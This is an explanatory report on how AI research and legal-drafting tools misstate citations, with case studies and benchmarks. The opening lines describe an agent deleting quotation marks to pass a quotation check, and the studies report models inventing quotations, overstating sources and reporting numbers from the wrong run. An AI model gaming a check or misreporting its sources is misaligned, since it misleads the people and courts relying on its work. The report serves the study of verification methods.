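An agent could do the same thing if the program reported only that a quotation had failed, because deleting the quotation marks would be the easiest way to pass the check. A better design would treat the failed quotation as a reason to doubt the whole sentence, and would check any rewritten version against the source.

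Checking whether the source supports the statement would require more than the cited page. Howe's brief cited page 985 of *Washington*, but the Sixth Circuit cited pages 983 and 984 for the decision to uphold the increase. A model judge given only page 985 might not be able to determine who won. *Anthony* is harder, because the court did set the increase aside. A check that compared only outcomes would pass the brief's description, and catching the error would require the court's reasons. Liu and colleagues' test of a GPT-5 agent suggests that a current model given the full decisions would have a good chance of catching both errors. But that agent also raised many false alarms, so someone would still have had to read the cases that the model flagged.

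*Washington* and *Anthony* were both misdescribed, and each came with an invented quotation. The quotations would have helped such a reader, because anyone looking for the quoted words would have had the right decision open. The table includes "probably" because a lenient judge might accept a quotation as a fair paraphrase. The court found no similar wording anywhere, but it did not discuss whether the commentary or *Washington* might support the same idea less directly.

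Thomson Reuters also had a tool for misstated holdings. It announced Mischaracterization Identification in October 2024, a year before Howe's principal brief, according to Legaltech Hub's *CoCounsel by Thomson Reuters*. *CoCounsel Skills, Prompts, and Workflows*, a 2026 Thomson Reuters help page, lists a tool for finding misrepresented quotations and paraphrases as a separate skill from drafting, so a user who only asked for a draft would not necessarily get the check. No public record shows whether Howe had access to either tool or used it.

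Howe's own review was the last check before filing. He spent six hours on the draft, but it is possible to spend that long adding arguments and improving sentences without opening the cases. The reply brief gave him a second chance to check the quotations, but it repeated two of the invented ones. The court ordered him to produce every authority and compare it with the briefs, which is roughly what he should have done before filing.

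### Which version of CoCounsel Howe used

Howe filed the principal brief six months before Thomson Reuters announced the rebuilt CoCounsel Legal. No source shows that the citation ledger existed in October 2025 or covered the feature Howe's office used, so *Farris* is not a test of the ledger.

The file name doesn't identify the feature either. In Thomson Reuters' *How CoCounsel works*, "skill results" means anything a user exports from one of the product's skills. Of the ten skills listed on the page, only AI-Assisted Research draws on Westlaw's legal database. The skill for drafting letters and memos works from the user's description. Users could combine the two, as Thomson Reuters' *Skill workflows* explained in December 2025, but they had to ask. In the company's example, a user researches a point of employment law, has CoCounsel draft a letter from the results, and then asks it to include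 the legal citations.

Howe's staff could thus have produced a draft without searching Westlaw. The model would then have taken the case names from the uploaded court documents or its training data and made up the quotations, which would fit the errors well. But a model can also misquote a decision it has just retrieved, and the court's summary of Howe's account doesn't mention whether anyone ran a search. The right check depends on which happened. If the model hadn't retrieved the decisions, the remedy is to make it do so, but if it had, only comparing the quotations with the decisions afterwards would help.

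Thomson Reuters does not appear to have commented publicly on *Farris*, but its response to an earlier case gives some idea of its position. In May 2025, after a federal court in California imposed sanctions over a brief with invented citations, Assie (2025) wrote in *AI in Legal* that the company had found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw was the source of the fabricated cases. Assie, who manages the company's business with large law firms, added that Quick Check had identified all the erroneous quotations and that customers should have a person verify every AI result. The court in *Farris* made much the same argument about human review. Thomson Reuters can't as easily blame another company's chatbot in *Farris*, because Howe named CoCounsel as the tool that wrote the first draft.

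One case can't show how often CoCounsel invents quotations. The court learned about the drafting from Howe's account and the files he submitted, and its opinion describes no technical examination of the software. The court had no reason to conduct one, since it was deciding whether the lawyer had done his job.

### How often courts find this kind of error

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), LexisNexis plans to sort false citations in court decisions into four types: an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, an invented quotation attributed to a real case, and an invented holding attributed to a real case. The errors in *Farris* belong to the last two types. Earlier in 2026, the same court dealt with a wider mix of errors in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys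 for Fake Citations* reports that two lawyers in that case cited more than 24 fake authorities, as well as real ones that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

Cases like *Farris*, with no fabricated authority, seem to be a minority of those that courts report. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about AI errors in court documents. Of its 43 entries dated from 23 April to 6 May 2026, 36 involve something fabricated, usually a case, and 5 involve only false quotations or misrepresented law. The other 2 have no category.

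One of the 36 is *Hill v. Workday*, for which Charlotin names CoCounsel as the tool and lists one fabricated case and one misrepresented case. For two others, he names LexisNexis products and lists only fabricated cases. If those labels are right, lawyers have filed non-existent cases even when using products from companies that own case databases, and checking that each case existed before delivering the output would have prevented this.

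The Fifth Circuit gave a different impression in February 2026, when it wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Both could be true, because the known cases are only those in which someone noticed the error and a court reported it (UNC Law Library). A clerk can discover a fabricated case with one search, but finding the error about *Anthony* requires reading the decision. The Sixth Circuit's judges read it after they had seen the file name.

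## Fourteen models' citations checked against the cited pages

Judges discovered the invented quotations in *Farris* by reading the cited cases. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting and consulting firm PwC automated that comparison for web research. They had 14 language models write reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages and checked each one against the sentences that cited it.

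The 130 research questions came from two public test sets. Each model ran as an agent with web search and had to follow a fixed citation format. A parser written in ordinary code split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the web addresses it cited.

Each pair got a score of 1 or 0 on each of three tests. The first checks whether the link works. In the second, a model judge decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. In the third, called Fact Check, the judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The traffic agent's press release, which doesn't contain the 12% figure, would pass the first two tests and fail the third. None of the tests checks whether the page itself is reliable.

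### Working links, missing facts

The table shows eight of the 14 models. The second column is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
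| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but their support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. By the judge's verdicts, at least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page that was on the right topic but didn't support the sentence citing it.

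Each model may have answered only 30 questions rather than 130. Every success rate in the paper is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. If each model answered 30, the 51% support score for Pixtral Large, an open model, comes from five reports, since it produced a cited report 16.7% of the time.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by setting seven different limits on tool calls, and they measured support at each limit.

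| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper gives the average fall in support as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4, which lost 79% of its starting score, and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 28%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, too few to count as deep research.

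The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each level. The two-call scores could come from very few citations, since 78.6% fits 11 out of 14 and 80.0% fits 4 out of 5. The 16.7% score is more reliable because, taken together, the three scores at that level imply at least about 120 citations, though perhaps from only a few reports.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. An agent that has gathered more passages has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. Some results from Hirsch and colleagues fit this explanation. In AI-Q, summaries of all the documents returned by a search failed their check 62% of the time, compared with 1% and 15% in two other systems that summarised one document at a time. However, the three systems used different models.

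Support fell as the cap rose, but the experiment doesn't establish that overload was the cause. A higher cap may also lead to longer reports, more detailed claims and more sources per sentence, any of which could lower the score. A direct test would give a model the same pages in small and large batches and ask it to write about the same facts.

Some evidence also suggests that agents read too little. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often reports draw firmer or broader conclusions than their cited documents allow. Systems that cited more documents overstated more, but within a single system the number of documents was almost unrelated to overstatement (a correlation of 0.03). *Cited but Not Verified* also argues that providers whose models cite more get less support per citation. This finding weakens that argument, which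 is also based on a comparison between systems.

GPT-5.6 Luna had also opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of clearly overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instruction alone reduced the share nearly as much. These results suggest that the volume of text was not the main problem, since adding whole documents should otherwise have made the reports worse.

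### What counts as a failed citation

Fact Check judges each sentence against one page at a time. The traffic agent might write that traffic was 12% below forecast and bus use rose by 6%, citing the evaluation for the first figure and the bus operator for the second. The two pages together support the sentence, but a strict judge would fail both citations because neither page contains both facts. Agents that search more probably write more sentences like this, so the scoring rule could cause some of the fall in citation scores as search depth increases.

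The parser also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which is sensible when the whole paragraph comes from one page. But if the agent adds its own estimate for the second city halfway through, the judge will check that estimate against an evaluation that never mentions the second city.

A support score of 48% doesn't mean that the other 52% of the sentences are false, because a score of 0 can mean that the page contradicts the sentence, that the fact is absent or that the judge is uncertain. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), a study of 77,272 claims in memos by four agents, the sources refuted only 1% to 2% of each agent's claims. Far more were partly verified, including 27% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 42% of those by Claude.

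How a test counts partial support can greatly change its result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations of real papers in answers to biomedical questions. Its main judge rated 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as citing the wrong paper. In a pass-or-fail test, the pass rate would therefore be either 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counted as a pass. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, has separate verdicts for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and lets several sources support a claim together.

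It is also unclear how much of each page the judge saw for Fact Check. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test. They don't mention a cut for Fact Check, but their pseudocode passes the same page text to both tests. The first 800 words are usually enough to identify a topic, but a figure in a long report may come much later. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting sources to a fixed opening section inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times over. If Fact Check used the shortened text, many of the citations it failed could be sound.

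### How far to trust the judge

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the Fact Check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with the reviewers. Even if it had agreed with them on all of 50 verdicts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of research agents. They planted a single error in a run or a report, had the judge score the original and altered versions separately, and counted a success only if the original scored higher. The highest success rates were 54.5% for errors in tool use, which include citing the wrong source, and 47.5% for errors in final reports.

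The Fact Check judge probably does better than those rates suggest. Ties counted as misses, and the judges had to read a whole run or report. When they scored only the relevant part of a report, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. The Fact Check judge has an easier task because it reads only one sentence and one page. But *Time to REFLECT* measures only how often judges notice errors, not how often they raise false alarms.

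Goo and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They ran five verifiers on the same cited answers, and the verifiers judged from about 3% to about 18% of the citations unsupported. Three of the verifiers also disagreed about which citations were unsupported, with one accepting 60% to 80% of the citations another had flagged.

On 208 scientific claims with human labels, a small specialised model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and 46% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% and 8% respectively. At these rates, if 60% of an agent's citations were sound, AttrScore would accept 72% of all its citations (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.46) and GPT-4o would accept 31%. The absolute scores in *Cited but Not Verified* are therefore hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy because they all had the same judge, although a judge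 may still treat long sentences or cautious wording differently.

Human labels can help set a judge's threshold, but only if the labelled errors are similar to the ones the judge needs to catch. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using irrelevant passages from the same papers as examples. On harder cases, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, the judge caught only 37% at the same threshold. Most failures in *Cited but Not Verified* are of this harder kind.

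### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that run experiments make similar errors when they report their own results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. A model judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. The benchmark's developers published the agents' working folders, so anyone can look for the run that produced each number.

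The researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the other 211, 158 matched the result described in the text and 53 did not. Six of the 53 had no possible source in the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. One paper gave a standard deviation from a different run as its method's error. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds. The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already traced, so it probably understates how often numbers lack support.

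Searching the files for a number is almost useless against this kind of error, because the number is there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a deterministic checker that also compares the words around it. If *C* is the set of words near the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words labelling a matching entry in the files, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls if the label is long and generic. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every false value. In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 because it matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration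 setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number and asked it for a verdict. The table shows how each method did on the 211 numbers.

| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 6% | 0% |
| Checker using surrounding words | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% |

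The model accepted 19 of the 47 numbers from the wrong source, even when given the candidate entries. The checker accepted far fewer, but it also did not certify half of the sound numbers, so a lack of certification isn't evidence of an error. The two work better together. Among numbers that the researchers had not used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, of which 51 were sound. Code could approve numbers that both accept and leave the rest for a person, who could use the model's verdicts to decide what to read first.

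### References that do not exist

Fabricated references need a different check. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether a reference in a scientific paper exists and whether details such as its title and authors are correct, but not whether the source supports the claim. One agent extracts the reference from the PDF, and another looks for it among those already verified. If it isn't there, two more search the web and scholarly databases, and a judge compares the details.

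On references from real manuscripts, *CiteAudit*'s system caught 95% of the 467 bad ones and wrongly rejected 5% of the 2,889 good ones. GPT-5.2 caught 78% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 48% of the good ones, although it had rejected none of the 3,586 good references in a cleaner test set. Shi and colleagues observed that general-purpose models don't reliably search even when told to. If only one reference in 100 were bad, about five in six flags would be wrong even with *CiteAudit*'s system.

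*Cited but Not Verified* cites *CiteAudit* for citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models. That range does not appear in the main text of *CiteAudit*, although an earlier version may have included it. The citation would pass the link and relevance tests.

### Results on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the Fact Check experiment on later models, but several studies cover related abilities. Newer models are very good at quoting. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. For Claude Opus 5, 98% of claims had a quotation that passed a word-for-word check, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash all of them did, compared with 34% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. Accurate quoting would make a ledger of passages more practical.

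Overstatement remains common. On one of the test sets used by Singha Roy and colleagues, the judge found clear overstatement in 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's main conclusions, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The true shares may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of a sample of these verdicts.

Current agents also differ widely in how many of their reported numbers can be verified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% for the other seven agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These are minimum figures because the checker fails to certify many sound numbers, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from only four papers.

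Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, yet the benchmark's model judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria for tracing numbers per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and the rest less accurately, but they would need more hand-labelled numbers from its papers to confirm this.

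## LaunderBench: what agents do with a weak source they can trace

Suppose an agent looks up the melting point of an alloy called Karneth bronze and finds five web pages that all give 924°C. An encyclopedia, a reference site, a trade newspaper and a collection of factsheets treat the figure as settled, and all four cite the fifth page. That page is a blog post by a hobbyist with a garage furnace, who never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure "just a hunch".

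An agent that cited all five pages would pass the citation checks described so far, because the pages exist, the agent has read them, and the figure appears on every one. But four of them only repeat the blog, so the only evidence is one guess. This is usually called circular reporting.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests what language models do with a weak source when the search results show which page cites which. It uses Karneth bronze, which is fictional, as a test case. The paper calls it laundering when a model presents a figure from such a source as established fact. As of August, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) had found no benchmark that traced a claim back to the reliability of its source.

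In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they labelled came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. These sources are mostly respectable, but ten papers that print the same agency story provide only one report.

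### Following the citations or the tone

Jiao and colleagues built 100 cases, each about a figure with a weak origin. They gave each model five pages in random order, with each page's web domain and the other results it cited, and asked for an answer and how well established it was. A model judge sorted the answers into four classes: stated as established fact, hedged, traced to the weak origin, or absent, meaning the answer didn't commit to the figure. On a sample of 72 answers, the majority of five human annotators always agreed with the judge about whether the answer stated the figure as fact.

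A model could avoid laundering by doubting everything, so 96 of the cases had a second version in which at least two independent records, such as a laboratory report, gave the same figure.

Seven of the twelve models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak cases, and the other five laundered at most 5%. The six worst models cited agreement among sources in 79% of their laundered answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that Karneth bronze's melting point was "widely documented across multiple sources". When one of the copying pages carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single source, no model laundered more than 4% of the cases.

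A model can get a low laundering rate by following the citations back to the blog, or just by noticing that the blogger sounds unsure. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral style. The cases in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages depended on one origin or two. The table shows how often nine of the models stated the figure as fact.

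| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
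| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

The neutral origins looked like register entries, which can be good evidence on their own, so a model that accepts one isn't necessarily wrong. The gap between the last two columns matters more. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers much when the citations changed. Haiku and Sonnet had avoided laundering in the first test mainly because of the self-descriptions on the weak pages.

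### What survives a handoff

Research systems often have one agent take notes on the sources and another write the answer from those notes. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, in agent systems generally, the first agent may be undecided between several answers but can pass on only one, which the next agent treats as settled.

Jiao and colleagues had four models write a short briefing on each weak case and then answer from the briefing, without the pages. They also had the models label the sourcing, for example as independent or circular, and tested the effect of including the label with the briefing. In the last column, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both the briefing and the label.

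| Model | Weak sourcing recognised | Laundered, briefing only | Laundered, with own label | Laundered, with Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised weak sourcing when asked about it, but usually didn't mention it in ordinary briefings. With Opus's labels, the four models laundered nothing and still stated all 384 well-sourced figures as fact.

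But the models were only following the label. When a weaker model wrongly labelled 41 weak cases as independently sourced, the four models stated the figure as fact in 159 of 164 answers. Developers therefore have to test the labelling model on both good and bad sources. GPT-5 mini labelled every case correctly. Mistral 7B also labelled all 100 weak cases correctly, but only one of the 96 well-sourced ones.

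A fixed English sentence carried the label as well as a data field did. When Opus had to explain the sourcing in its own words, the models still laundered nothing, but they stated only 344 of the 384 well-sourced figures as fact, because the briefings sometimes added other caveats. A citation ledger would be a natural place for the label, since later agents could read it without anyone rewriting it.

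*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also points to rewriting as the main problem. A new agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had gathered it. In the settings with the largest losses, repeated compression of a 300-character note accounted for 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's.

Labels can help even when the model can read the pages themselves. On 30 of the weak cases, GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 when the prompt spelled out which page cited which, but only 6 when it listed the origins and none when it stated the type of sourcing.

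### When nobody lists who copied whom

Real search results rarely come with a complete list of citations, so a system would have to work out which pages are copies. Metales and colleagues' text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 copies that language models had reworded. A second method, which looked for names that were missing from the earlier article, recognised most of the reworded copies but only 17% of real articles derived from the same source.

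Rewording can also make copies more persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetition. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims about invented people after three identical reports, and 100% after three differently worded reports.

Search may also miss the weak origin. In a pilot by Jiao and colleagues, when the models were given only the confident copies, Claude Haiku laundered 5 of 30 cases and GPT-4o-mini laundered 23.

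The laundering rates also depend on which model wrote the cases. The five worst commercial models averaged 67% on the main set, written by Claude Opus, but 31% on a smaller set by o3 and 39% on one by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same five models had the problem on every set. The researchers collected their results in June and July 2026, before the current generation of models.

They also tested 20 documented cases from the real web, including a hoax about the inventor of the toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini stated 12 as fact and Claude Opus stated one. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the models may have been trained on the debunkings, so the results can't show how often agents launder claims in ordinary use.

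A system that can detect when two reports share a source must still weigh how much the second one adds. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial can produce several. For three medical claims, GPT-5.5 always picked out the paper from an independent trial when asked directly. But when prompted in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation all 15 times. On two further claims, it did so in 8 of 10 calls, but in none when the prompt identified the trials and told it to group papers by trial. The same instruction did not help two smaller models.

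A rule that counts each source once can also discard independent evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and told them how closely each source's reports depended on one another. Three reports from one source should count as one if they are copies, but as three if their errors are independent. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744 trials, and their probability estimates became less accurate.

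*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) allows for this difference. Its model judge groups an agent's cited sources by where their evidence originally came from and fails the agent if they all share one origin. Two reporters who gathered the facts separately at the same event count as two origins.

### Passages that change an answer without a citation

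An answer can also depend on passages that the agent doesn't cite. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, call the mismatch the citation-influence gap. Their system answers a question from ten retrieved passages, then removes one passage, answers again and compares the results. It repeats this for every passage and gives each an influence score:

0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

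Each change ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). A passage counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question and also meets a minimum.

Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system correctly identified both as American and cited the two passages that the test set lists as evidence, so its citations received a perfect audit score. But only one of the two cited passages counted as influential, while seven of the eight uncited passages did. They suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

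That question is the only evidence they give for the gap. They audited citations on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test, which takes 11 runs per question. The median rule also marks at least half the passages as influential unless the scores are very low. In the example, the average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited passage with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any passage changed most of the answer's wording, perhaps only because small models easily rephrase their answers.

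The method has a more basic problem with repeated information. An agent could still answer 924°C after losing any one of the five pages on Karneth bronze, so the test might show that none of the five had any influence. Removing all the pages that share an origin at once would avoid this, but the system would first have to identify them. A high score also doesn't mean that a passage supports the answer.

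### Grading each link in the chain

Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, proposes recording how reliable each source and processing step is. PROV records can describe the steps but don't grade them. Raja models the proposal on hadith scholarship, the Islamic discipline that assesses reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Its scholars attached a full chain of transmitters to each report and graded every transmitter for integrity and precision. A chain is only as reliable as its weakest transmitter, and a chain with a gap counts as weak. Independent chains can strengthen a report, but scholars judge its content separately because a reliable chain can still carry an error.

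In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, extraction programs, models and people, each with a separate grade for each subject. The system grades a claim's chain and checks whether the claim contradicts what it already holds. Based on both, it serves the claim, sends it to a person or quarantines it.

Raja tested this offline on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with planted errors. Four processing programs introduced errors at different rates, and the system had to grade the programs from audited samples. It graded three roughly correctly but never graded the fourth, which had the highest error rate, 18%. Raja says this was because the program appeared too rarely in the samples. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that each claim went through an extraction program chosen at random with equal odds.

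None of the claims the system served contained a planted error, but it served at most 4.8% of all claims in the main comparison. The content check was inconclusive for most sentences, so most claims needed human review. The experiment also assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes, which may partly explain why no errors got through. The comparison system served 20% of claims with a 15% error rate, but Raja could not get the two systems to serve the same share of claims and so doesn't claim that grading works better. Nobody appears to have tested the method in a live system.

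In the Karneth bronze case, the blog's poor grade would limit every chain that passed through it only if the system knew the other pages had copied the blog. Raja's example chains start with the document the system retrieved and record what happened to it afterwards. If the encyclopedia had a good grade and nobody had recorded where it got the figure, its chain would look sound. Raja acknowledges that the method doesn't address seemingly independent sources that repeat the same mistake.

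## Three reflection agents: LexisNexis, Google's AI co-scientist and AllPath

Raja's method would leave most claims for a person to review. With a reflection agent, a language model does part of that review. LexisNexis uses one to review contracts, Google to review scientific hypotheses, and a personal trading system called AllPath to review its own trading rules. The three agents receive different kinds of evidence and differ greatly in how much control they have over the result.

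### Contracts and citations at LexisNexis

Min Chen, chief AI officer at LexisNexis, described to VentureBeat two agents in Protégé, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. A planner agent splits a legal research question into sub-questions, which the user can edit. A reflection agent drafts transactional documents, such as contracts, then criticises its first draft and redrafts the document in response.

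Chen gave the example of an answer that deals correctly with only three of the five legal considerations a question raises, which the company wants to avoid. Checking citations would not reveal the gap, because every sentence could be well supported. A list of sub-questions makes the gap easier to find, since a program can look for any that have no answer. But if the planner overlooked two of the considerations, the answer would match the plan and still be incomplete, unless the user noticed and added them.

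VentureBeat's article doesn't explain how many rounds of criticism the reflection agent goes through, whether a second model does the criticising, or what the critic sees besides the draft. What the critic sees limits which errors it can find. A critic that reads only the draft of a supply contract can find a contradiction if one clause caps the seller's liability at £1 million and another makes it unlimited. But if both clauses set the cap at £1 million and the parties had agreed on £2 million by email, the critic would need the email to find the error.

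In May 2026, LawNext reported that LexisNexis's Protégé would show users a plan before carrying out a task, and that it had new agents for drafting contracts, motions, briefs and deal documents. That year LexisNexis also added markers to Protégé based on Shepard's, its counterpart to KeyCite. They flag any citation, whether a lawyer or an AI wrote it, that the system can't verify against LexisNexis's own sources. LexisNexis said this confirms that the authority exists and can be retrieved, and LawNext's reporter inferred that it doesn't test whether the authority supports the point it's cited for. Every authority in Howe's briefs was real, so the markers would probably have flagged none of them.

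Jeff Reihl, the chief technology officer, told LawNext that the earlier system followed fixed steps to draft a brief, while the August version can "check its work and then loop back and redo it" if the result doesn't fully answer the request. The loop therefore seems to end when the system's own check passes. Users can change the plan before the system starts work, for example to correct the jurisdiction.

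Reihl said that the Shepard's check now also covers whether a case is still good law and whether it is relevant to the task. But a relevant case may not support the claim it is cited for. *Washington* concerned the same kind of sentence increase as Farris's appeal, so it would probably pass a relevance check, even though the brief reported the opposite of its actual outcome. The check might have flagged *Anthony*, which depended on a different subsection.

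All of this information comes from LexisNexis. Chen said that her team measures citation accuracy, hallucination rates and completeness, but the company does not appear to have published results for the reflection agent or the new loop. When it launched an earlier addition, Protégé General AI, LexisNexis reported that customers found it helpful for validating citations, which doesn't measure how often it makes errors. The figures from Magesh and colleagues are for the older Lexis+ AI.

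LawNext's reporter asked whether a lawyer could now give the system an opponent's motion, go for coffee and come back to a finished reply. Alexandra Smyth, LexisNexis's general counsel, answered "somewhere between the two" and said users must still review the result.

### Six kinds of review in Co-Scientist

Google has published much more about its reviewer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research goal from a scientist and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. The paper began as a preprint called *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published it in May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

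A Generation agent proposes hypotheses and a Reflection agent reviews them. A Ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares two hypotheses at a time, often by simulating a debate between experts. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when it wins. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the best ones, which then go through the same process. All the agents in the study ran on Gemini 2.0 models, with different instructions.

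The Reflection agent has six kinds of review:

| Review | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Initial | Screens out flawed, unoriginal or unsafe ideas, without searching |
| Full | Searches the literature and judges the assumptions, reasoning and novelty |
| Deep verification | Splits the hypothesis into assumptions and smaller sub-assumptions, and judges each one separately |
| Observation | Looks for published results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories do |
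| Simulation | Goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for ways it could fail |
| Recurrent | Repeats the full review, using lessons from earlier reviews and the tournament |

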